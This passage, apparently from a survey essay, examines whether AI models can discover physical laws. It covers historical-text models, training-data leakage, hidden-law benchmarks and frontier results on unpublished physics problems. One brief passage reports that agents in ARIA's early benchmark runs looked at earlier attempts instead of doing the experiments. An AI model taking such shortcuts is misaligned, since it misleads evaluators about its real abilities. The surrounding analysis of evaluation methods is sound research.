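talkie's text ends before the electronic computer, so Python, which appeared in 1991, should be completely new to it. This makes the language a good test of whether a model can use a method with no training exposure to it at all. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, then asked for a new one. They ran the test on a series of vintage models of increasing size, each paired with a modern twin.

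The vintage models solved some problems, and larger ones solved slightly more, but they still solved far fewer than their twins. Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

In the best of the published solutions, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a five-place shift cipher, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. talkie's training text could have included the idea, because ciphers and subtraction are both much older than 1931, but it had to learn from the prompt where the shift appeared in the unfamiliar notation.

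However, the scoring was generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts would pass about 63% of the time. Over that many attempts, a model that often copies an example with small random changes will occasionally make the right one. The share of attempts in which talkie changed the plus sign would be better evidence of understanding than whether it ever did.

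The test shows that a language model can write something in a notation absent from its training text, but not that it could learn a complicated procedure this way. Duval's algorithm, for instance, needs three positions that move by different rules, which is much more than a one-line program or a single changed sign requires.

### Later knowledge in old collections

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but some later text got into talkie's training data. When they asked it who was US president in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had checked each document for telltale combinations of words, but their filter missed some.

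Besides wrong dates and later prefaces, the way a library dates its journals can let later knowledge into the training text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to this source. Their main collection, from Harvard's library, gives each item one primary date. For a journal this can be the year of the first issue, so a volume from the 1960s may be treated as Victorian. TypewriterLM had learned in this way about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

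This fault is especially serious for a test on relativity, because physicists publish in long-running journals. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, which began in 1827, carried Willem de Sitter's papers on general relativity in 1916 and 1917. Those papers introduced the theory to many English-speaking scientists. The *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, which began in 1665, published the results of the 1919 eclipse expedition. A filter that dated each journal by its first issue would let all of these papers into a 1911 library. Removing the journals altogether would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the physics the model needs.

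Leakage is also difficult to measure. Luo and colleagues asked each model to identify historical events from before and after its cutoff and give the year of each.

| Model | Earlier events identified with the right year | Later events identified with the right year | Later events identified, year ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
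| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These low rates are weak evidence that little leaked, because GPT-1900 could identify hardly any events from its own period either. It would have failed to reveal most leaked facts. talkie recalls much more, but testing it on 1,025 later events revealed no leak under the strict standard, while a direct question about Roosevelt did. Researchers running the Einstein test would therefore have to ask specifically about relativity, in many different ways, and also search the training text for it.

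That search needs access to the text. Willison (2026) notes that anyone may use and modify talkie's two versions under an open licence, and hopes that the researchers will release the training data too. Luo and colleagues have made their model and data public.

### Modern writers and graders

Post-training needs sample conversations and graded answers, and for a vintage model nobody from the period is available to supply them.

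Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and the average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this process made its behaviour less true to the period. After it, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists.

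A modern grader can leak the answer through its scores, which is a bigger problem for the relativity test than style. Suppose a model explains the photoelectric effect in a hundred ways, and one happens to mention packets of light. The grader may give that answer a higher score because it matches modern physics. REINFORCE then makes the model more likely to mention packets, and after enough rounds it may do so regularly without having derived the idea from the evidence. The grader's knowledge would have shaped the answer even though the training text contained no documents about photons. GPT-1900 ran this risk because Hla rewarded it for its reasoning about the same phenomena he tested it on.

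Luo and colleagues avoided most modern influence by taking every answer in their sample conversations from an old document. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in the source passage $p$ and $A$ is a short list of grammatical words such as "the", their program accepts an answer only if all its words belong to

$$V(p) \cup A.$$

A modern model wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write questions itself, producing another 287,860 question-answer pairs after filtering. The restriction reduced performance only slightly. In a comparison on 376 prompts, judges preferred one version of TypewriterLM to GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases and another version in 42.0%, although GPT-1900 had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. TypewriterLM is about twice as large, so the comparison may understate how much the restriction reduced performance.

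This method can teach a model to converse, but not to reason through a long problem in physics. Old textbooks could help with that, since many include exercises with solutions at the back. A simple program could check the model's answers against those solutions, giving it practice in mechanics and geometry without a grader exposed to Einstein's work.

### The supply and legibility of old text

The amount of old text limits how large a vintage model can usefully be. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The model talkie matches this ratio exactly, with 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues came close, with about 140 billion tokens for 7.24 billion parameters, but only by training on their collection 2.6 times.

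Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931. By the same rule, a trillion tokens would be enough for about 50 billion parameters. They expect a model trained on this text to be about as capable as the one behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far less capable than 2026 systems. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text, because it excludes two decades of newspapers and journals.

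Only a small part of the text is about physics. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of the tokens in Luo and colleagues' collection, although the library books also include some science. Since unrelated text makes rare facts harder to retain, a model trained once on the key papers could retain very little of them. Extra training on physics, which Hla used, is a sensible response.

Much of the text also contains errors, because nobody published digitally in 1930 and software has to recognise the letters in scanned pages. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same works. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the standard machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software built on language models makes fewer mistakes, but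 it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

Text-recognition errors probably damage equations more than prose. A novel with a few wrong letters is still readable, but a lost superscript turns $c^2$ into $c2$, and a misread index can make a tensor equation meaningless. Recognition software trained on modern physics might also "correct" an old equation into its later form. Levine and colleagues are building their own recognition system from old material to avoid such changes. They planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but do not appear to have done so by early October.

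A collection in English has a further gap, because most of the ingredients of general relativity were written in other languages. Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita's survey of tensor calculus is in French. Clifford had translated Riemann's lecture on curved spaces in 1873, but Einstein's first paper on special relativity and Minkowski's on spacetime did not appear together in an English book until 1920. The training text of an English-only model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore contain much less of this work than a physicist in Zurich or Berlin knew, and might not include the equivalence principle. talkie's text is mostly English because its developers wanted to check the sources in their own language, but they call adding other languages a high priority.

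## Finding laws in invented and disguised worlds

The leading language models were all trained on text about general relativity, and the historical-text models that were not are too weak for a fair test. Researchers therefore give capable models problems whose answers can't have been in their training data. Most build a hidden-law world, a simulated environment with invented laws that a model must find by observation or experiment. Others use a real discovery but hide the names.

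Programs that find equations in data are much older than language models. BACON, which Pat Langley described in 1981, rediscovered laws such as Kepler's from tables of measurements. AI Feynman (2020) used clues from physics, such as units and symmetries, but *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* notes that it recovers known equation forms and does not invent new terms.

### Predicting orbits without finding the force

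A system can predict something accurately without containing the law behind it. Kepler's ellipses gave the positions of the planets decades before Newton explained the orbits with a gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, would progress from predicting orbits to finding Newton's law by itself.

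Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems instead of text. Each system was a list of positions for a sun and up to ten planets, recorded at regular intervals. The model learned to predict the next position, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (an $R^2$ of 1 means no error).

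The next question was whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The model could only output positions, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a few examples of correct forces. They reasoned that a model that already relied on Newton's law would need very few examples to work out the rest, as a physicist would. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points. The model predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

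To find out what law the model was following, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. When they applied the same search to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

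This comparison was not quite even, because the simple method received the masses, while the transformer had to infer their effect from two sample forces per test system. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path does not reveal that mass, since all bodies fall alike. This disadvantage might explain some of the strange formulas, but not the failure in our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that the masses no longer mattered.

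An experiment with the board game Othello suggests a reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the same moves legal. They had apparently kept only the information about the board that they needed to predict moves. A model may likewise be able to predict orbits without representing forces.

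Vafa and colleagues also tried three language models that had certainly read Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw the 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But it suggests that a model can know a law and still fail to recognise when it applies.

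### Three changes that produced Newton's force

In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how positions were represented in the transformer's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the model's internal map of space was still distorted after training, and applying an inverse-square law requires measuring distance.

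They therefore gave a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors grew quickly when the model built on its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to recover from such errors.

The model now predicted orbits well, but it still worked like Kepler. When it could see 100 earlier positions, Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$), and the force less well (about 0.9). Finally, they let it see only the two latest positions, and the results reversed, to about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

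Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If $\vec r_i$ is the position at step $i$, $\vec a_i$ the acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a_i(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and only the last term depends on gravity. A model that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore compute the acceleration in some form, so it's not very surprising that Liu and colleagues found it. They also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The model that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would have kept that model, which used ellipses, and discarded the one that computed the force.

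Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only find quantities that the researcher looks for, and that the model never writes down a law. Their data were also simpler, because every sun had the same mass. Still, the two papers together show that a model's success at prediction doesn't determine what it has learned, and that small design choices can change what it learns. Neither paper shows that a language model trained on physics books would have the same difficulty, since the laws are written out in those books.

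### Altered versions of known laws

Unlike the orbit transformers, a language model can run experiments and propose a formula. NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, tests this with 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), each task changes a well-known law while keeping its units consistent, so the remembered formula is wrong. For example, a designer might make gravity weaken with the cube of distance and change the units of the constant to match. The model chooses which experiments to run and must then state the altered law.

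*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes 27 combinations for each area of physics, made from three levels of difficulty for the equation, three altered laws and three kinds of setting. In the easiest setting the law stands alone. In the other two it is part of a larger system with other, known equations, and the model has to work backwards from the system's behaviour to find the law.

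The main score is the share of tasks in which the proposed formula is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one, whatever the values of its constants. A language model makes this judgement. A second score compares the predictions $\hat y_i$ with the true values $y_i$ at 5,000 points:

$$\mathrm{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log(\hat y_i + 1) - \log(y_i + 1)\right]^2}.$$

For large values, this penalizes a prediction that is double the correct value equally at any scale. For values far below 1, the penalty is close to zero. Predicting 0.002 when the answer is 0.001 adds only about 0.001 to the difference inside the brackets. A wrong law for a very weak force could therefore get a good numerical score, which is a reason to trust the comparison of formulas more than the score.

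NewtonBench doesn't test one difficult part of discovery, identifying the relevant variables. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that these are already known in each task. A model given two masses and a distance doesn't need to find out that temperature and colour are irrelevant.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses more open-ended worlds. The first is a room with ordinary physics, three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of the other fourteen changes one law. The ordinary room is a useful control because any strange law a model reports there, or any effect of the tile on the balls, is a false positive.

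### From an orbit to a law of gravity

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, pairs familiar laws with slightly altered ones to test whether a model will give up the familiar law when the data contradict it. In one pair, a Claude Code agent that could write and run Python programs had to infer the force law from a table of observations with neutral variable names and no mention of gravity. The force was proportional to $1/r^2$ in the familiar world and to $1/r^{2.3}$ in the altered one.

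At first glance the altered orbit looks ordinary. The body circles a centre and speeds up as it approaches, which suggests an attraction, and a model that relied on memory would answer $1/r^2$. But under an inverse-square force, the point of closest approach stays in the same direction. In the altered world it moves round. If the force is proportional to $1/r^p$ and the orbit is nearly circular, the angle between one closest approach and the next is

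$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{3-p}}.$$

The orbiting body sweeps exactly 360° between closest approaches when $p = 2$ and about 430° when $p = 2.3$, so in the second case the closest approach shifts by about 70° each time. One can therefore measure the shift and solve for $p$. In one run that Chauhan examined, the agent used the shift to reject an exponent of 2 and arrived at about 2.30.

Chauhan checked each proposed law in two ways. A program compared the formula with the hidden law, and a simulation used the formula to predict the rest of the orbit and a new one that started differently. The agent found the right exponent in four of five altered gravity worlds, but its predictions passed in only one. Chauhan thinks small errors may have built up over several orbits. By the formula above, an exponent of 2.31 instead of 2.30 would turn the orbit about 3° too far each time round, or 31° after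 ten orbits.

### When the familiar law fits well enough

With air resistance, the results were the other way round.

| World | Familiar law | Altered law | Predictions passed | Altered law found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | $1/r^2$ | $1/r^{2.3}$ | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | speed | speed$^{1.6}$ | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | stretch | stretch$^{1.3}$ | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | standard swing | extra force at large angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

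In one of the drag worlds, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. The familiar law passed both prediction tests, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. Drag brings every object towards rest, so different laws can soon give similar predictions.

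A preference for simple laws is usually sensible, even if this run looks like a model choosing a familiar belief over its own evidence. Einstein, for example, was right to discount the reported anomalies in the orbits of the Earth and Mars. A better agent would have looked for an experiment in which the two laws gave clearly different results, but Chauhan's agent had only a fixed table of observations.

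The study can't show how much familiarity mattered in general. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and just two of the graded runs used familiar laws. The agent succeeded in both, but two runs are too few for a comparison. He had also not finished checking whether the data in each world were good enough to tell the two laws apart, so the spring failures may have been unavoidable. In another family of worlds, agents kept finding a conserved quantity that he had not intended, and he excluded it from his main conclusions.

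*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives a more extreme example of how a prediction test can mislead. The test checks whether a simplified description of a system can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, because zero stays zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, though it contained no information about them. It always failed a second test, which required the description to preserve measurable quantities.

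### Physics in everyday language

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented worlds in plain words instead of tables of numbers. He used three:

- **$F = mv$.** Force produces speed, not acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nobody pushes it.
- **Aristotelian mechanics.** The model must reason within Aristotle's physics and set aside later criticisms of it.
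- **Decay World.** Invented laws cover four areas of physics.

The test has four stages. The model reads 10 to 12 observations and infers rules from them. It then restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, predicts what will happen in new situations, and reviews its own work for mistakes. Each stage is a new session in which the model sees only the text it produced earlier. Two language models grade the answers, and if they disagree too much, a person decides the grade.

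Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together they passed the first three stages in 6 of 15 trials in the $F = mv$ world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World, even though Zhang graded Decay World on one fewer criterion. With so few trials, 6 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 64%.

The first two worlds are also more familiar than they seem. Aristotle's physics is in the training data, and teachers often summarise it as $F = mv$. Only Decay World was new, but it was also the most complicated, so the results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar laws from that of having more laws.

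In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong but often got its size wrong, because they reverted to ordinary physics. The invented law $F = mv$ can illustrate a similar mistake. Under this law, a cart pushed with a constant force for twice as long goes twice as far, while under Newton's laws a cart that starts from rest goes four times as far. A model that reverted to Newton's laws would correctly predict that the cart goes farther, but its answer would be four times as far instead of twice. The models in RosettaBench reverted to Python in the same way.

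Reviewing their own work did not help the models much. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an earlier mistake, the model reported no mistake. This matters for deriving relativity because Einstein had to discover that his own assumption about flat space was wrong. Trying different subsets of the assumptions, as Zahavy suggests, may work better than asking a model to check its answer.

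### Worlds with laboratory instruments

The Albert Benchmark gives models more freedom to experiment. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, presented it in June 2026. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has around five rules that differ from Earth's, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. ARIA has withheld the rules so that future models can't learn them in training.

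A language model plays several roles in turn. The explorer makes some initial observations. The theorist proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment, and the director picks the one to test. The technician runs the experiment. The last three steps repeat until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the records grow too long, another role summarizes them.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, and some of those rules were not found by any model. ARIA reports a large improvement over the previous six months.

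ARIA's scoring favours the models by keeping the best of three runs in each world and not penalising wrong rules. A model could therefore submit a long list of guesses and get credit for the few that were right. However, partly correct rules earn nothing, which counts against the models. The best of three runs is a reasonable measure of whether a model can *ever* find an unfamiliar law, but it doesn't show how far a scientist could trust any one theory.

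In some early runs, agents could see old records and sometimes looked at earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs. ARIA also raises the concern that if language models help design the worlds, they may choose rules that are easy for language models to guess.

Even with these reservations, GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is good evidence that a language model can find laws it has not read. ARC-AGI-3 provides similar evidence for the rules of invented games. Both contradict the strong claim that models can only repeat what is in their training data. The weaker results in ecology, genetics and physics suggest that the ability is uneven, although newer models may do better.

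### Real discoveries with the names hidden

An invented law has no history, so finding it may not resemble a real scientific revolution. Disguised puzzles such as those in AInstein keep the real problem but are meant to stop the model from recognising it. If the model solves one, the tester still has to show that the model didn't recognise the original problem.

The experiment with replaced names in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested whether an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters could pick out a reinterpretation, meaning a new theory that makes the same predictions as an old one with less structure, as special relativity did by removing Lorentz's ether. The model saw each episode twelve times in each version, including a third version that also left out the statistics on how well each account fitted the data.

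| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names and statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging it. The quasicrystal result supports this, because accuracy fell from 100% to the 50% expected from guessing when the names were removed.

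The invented episodes fit the explanation less well. The model could not have read their history, yet its accuracy fell from 83% with the original names to 25% with replacements. The original names may have helped it understand what each theory was about. People also find an argument harder to follow when every noun is a meaningless label, so the overall drop in accuracy probably comes from both lost recognition and lost understanding.

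The sample is also very small, at only five problems, and the model is much weaker than the leading ones. Excluding the relativity problem, the model was right in 17 of 48 trials with replaced names, or 35%. That is lower than guessing would give, but with only four problems the difference could easily be due to chance.

A tester could disguise the factor $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ that apparently revealed relativity. Substituting $v = \tanh\varphi$ turns it into $\cosh\varphi$, or a table of numbers could replace the formula. But a capable model might recognise $\cosh\varphi$ too, or fit a formula to the table and recognise that. General relativity would be at least as hard to disguise, because few other theories use ten functions to describe a curved four-dimensional space.

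### What the designer has already chosen

The gravity world with the altered exponent has a real counterpart. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law. For an exponent $p$ very close to 2, the extra turn per orbit is about $\pi(p-2)$ radians. Mercury's extra turn is $5.02\times10^{-7}$ radians, which gives

$$p \approx 2 + \frac{5.02\times10^{-7}}{\pi} \approx 2.00000016,$$

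the value that Hall proposed. In Chauhan's world this reasoning gives the right answer, because the designer changed nothing but the exponent. In the real world it was wrong, and within about ten years Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's orbit had ruled it out. A model that is excellent at finding altered exponents might do just what Hall did.

A hidden-law world can show whether a model can infer an unfamiliar law from a range of possibilities the world's designer considered. The model can often guess that range even when it isn't told. For example, someone who has seen a few NewtonBench tasks would try different exponents first. Einstein had no such hint that gravity might be part of the geometry of spacetime.

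Many discoveries in physics also began with a need for consistency rather than a measurement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* finds that its own measurement-based method could account for only two of eight new concepts in the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. For instance, physicists proposed that quarks have a property called colour because quantum theory would otherwise forbid a particle they had already observed. Similarly, Einstein made his final correction to the field equations because he needed it to conserve energy and momentum. Giving a model measurements and checking its formula against a hidden one does little to test this kind of reasoning.

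A simulated world cannot require mathematics that nobody has invented, because its designer must write the laws as a program. This would be a serious limitation for a test modelled on Newton, who had to develop calculus, but less so for one modelled on Einstein, who found the mathematics he needed in published work. His decision to apply it to gravity is harder to test. A designer could build a world with curved spacetime and let the model make only local measurements, but current models have been trained on texts that explain gravity as curvature and would probably try the idea early. The test would be more informative with a model trained on historical texts that included Riemann's work but not Einstein's, if someone could train one capable enough to do the experiments.

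## What current models have done on unsolved problems in physics and mathematics

Current models cannot rediscover relativity, but they can attempt questions whose answers nobody has published. A correct answer to such a question cannot have come straight from the training data, although the methods behind it may have. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum of solutions in *FrontierMath Erdős*. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that already exists somewhere in the literature. Towards the other end, it combines known results in a way that counts as legitimate research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

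### Unpublished calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. The specialists knew the answers but had not published them. Many had changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them.

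One problem is to find the Page time of a particular black hole, the time when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. The published calculation is for a five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, work out how the solutions behave near points where the equations break down, and solve the equations numerically. Someone who worked on the original paper needed about a day to solve the problem.

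GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without hints, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Both could search the web and run programs. Astra failed only on a problem that required finding an equation to produce a given curve. Several of its other answers seemed wrong at first, but the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers agreed with Astra's.

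When Chandra and colleagues turned off web search, Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, so they conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn an obscure algorithm from one exposure, since such formulas are far rarer than the facts in a popular encyclopedia. But nobody counted how often each formula occurred in the training data, and later papers often repeat formulas from earlier ones. Some of the problems also came with key references.

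Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out leakage, because some specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions. On the Page time problem, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, much as other models reverted to ordinary Python.

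Older physics tests had made models look much worse. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six of these tests. For four of them, the physicists reviewed 250 questions on which graders had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, and found only 12 genuine errors by the model. In the rest, the question was flawed, the official solution was wrong or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the official solution was written as $\sqrt6P/18$, which is the same value.

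GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the CritPt test rose from 32.3% on 70 problems to 87.5% on the 54 that Ansari and colleagues kept. (The 94.4% in news reports is the more lenient pass@4 score.) Better grading seems to explain most of the rise, since the model already scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems before anyone reworded them. However, the physicists did not have the official answers and had to derive their own.

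### Whole research projects

Researchers rarely start with questions as precise as those in *TheoPhysEval*. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks built from projects that physicists had carried out themselves. The agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It must then read the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and it meets every essential requirement set by the physicist who did the project.

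Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, with 46 of 168 attempts (27.4%), while Astra passed 23.2%. Judged on their numbers alone, 45.8% of Opus 5.5's attempts and 39.3% of Astra's were right. These results are much lower than those on *TheoPhysEval*, even though the physicists had already published the research behind 18 of the tasks.

You et al. examined Astra's failures and found that weak reasoning contributed to 48% of them and poor physical intuition to 34%. Some agents, for example, checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake. Others kept adjusting the wrong part of a faulty calculation. Few failures came from missing knowledge or mistakes in the physics.

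A language model graded the papers, and it may have been too strict or too lenient in places. It gave the physicists' own work an average of 96.2%, which suggests the criteria were reasonable. People who reviewed Astra's 168 attempts found nine that had failed unfairly, too few to change the overall result.

Ansari and colleagues at Yale tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents did not fully solve any of them, although agents of the same kind had succeeded in mathematics.

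### A formula for scattering gluons

In February 2026 two OpenAI models contributed to a new result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied gluon scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision. A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its motion. Physicists had often presumed that the amplitude for one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons was zero at tree level, the simplest approximation.

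The usual argument that this amplitude is zero starts from the $n$ polarisation vectors of $n$ gluons, which are all perpendicular to one another for a suitable choice of reference direction. Each must then combine with a momentum to contribute to the amplitude, but the diagrams supply at most $n-2$ momenta. The argument fails when the momenta line up in a way that Guevara and colleagues call half-collinear, because that choice of reference direction isn't available. A nonzero amplitude with this alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so the result does not directly describe collisions in a laboratory.

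For four gluons, the essential part of the amplitude is

$$A_{1234} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{23}\,s_{41} + s_{12}\,s_{34}\right),$$

where each $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the momenta of two gluons. The amplitude can therefore be only $1$, $0$ or $-1$. For six gluons there are already 32 terms. In the special case where one minus gluon decays into plus gluons, these long expressions collapse into a product of $n-2$ simple factors with a sign in front.

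GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the general formula for this case, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Guevara and colleagues then checked the formula by hand against a standard recursion, which builds each amplitude from smaller ones. They also confirmed that it obeys several rules any such amplitude must satisfy. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), gives matching results for gravitons, the hypothetical quantum particles of gravity.

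The model found a general rule from a handful of cases, which is part of discovery. But physicists had chosen the question, and they had good reason to expect a simple answer because Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor had long ago found a one-term formula for the neighbouring case with two minus gluons.

### A proposal for quantum gravity

The claim closest in ambition to general relativity came in November 2026, when *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a way to quantize gravity in empty spacetime without starting from a fixed background. Physicists have a quantum theory of every other force, but when they treat gravity as small quantum ripples on a fixed background, their calculations produce infinities that they cannot remove in the usual way.

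The method starts from a causal diamond, the region of events that lie in the future of one event and the past of another, bounded by light cones. Chandrasekaran solves Einstein's equations for the gravitational data on those cones, turns the data into quantum quantities and joins neighbouring regions. He claims that the resulting sums are finite, including the one for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives an infinity.

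He also recovers several known results. One is the entropy of a black hole whose horizon has area $A$,

$$S = \frac{k_B c^3 A}{4G\hbar},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. Another is a small correction to this formula that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method. At low energies, Einstein's equations reappear.

RBC-Ukraine reports that Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra for several months, using about 400 million tokens, and that the model helped with calculations and proofs. The article calls him an OpenAI physicist, but the preprint lists his address as Stanford University. OpenAI provided the computing power, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The work appears to have been a long collaboration directed by a physicist, but these accounts don't establish whether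 the central idea came from him or the model. Much of the framework already existed, including the version of general relativity he starts from and ways of describing gravity using data on light cones.

IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems caused by the use of AI, and that Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist known for his criticism of string theory, called the work a "publicity stunt". Oppenheim's criticism matters more for judging the physics, but IO+ does not explain which steps he objected to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Chandrasekaran's perseverance.

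If the derivation is sound, its agreement with Sen's correction would be good evidence for the method. The agreement is weaker evidence that the derivation is sound, because the number to be matched could have been available to both Chandrasekaran and the model. Science 2.0 suggests asking how many candidates the developers of any such theory tried before publishing the one that matched. A numerical prediction published before anyone has the data would be a better test. RBC-Ukraine notes that the theory still leaves out matter, has no established measurable consequence that would distinguish it from its rivals, and has not yet been independently reviewed.

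### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

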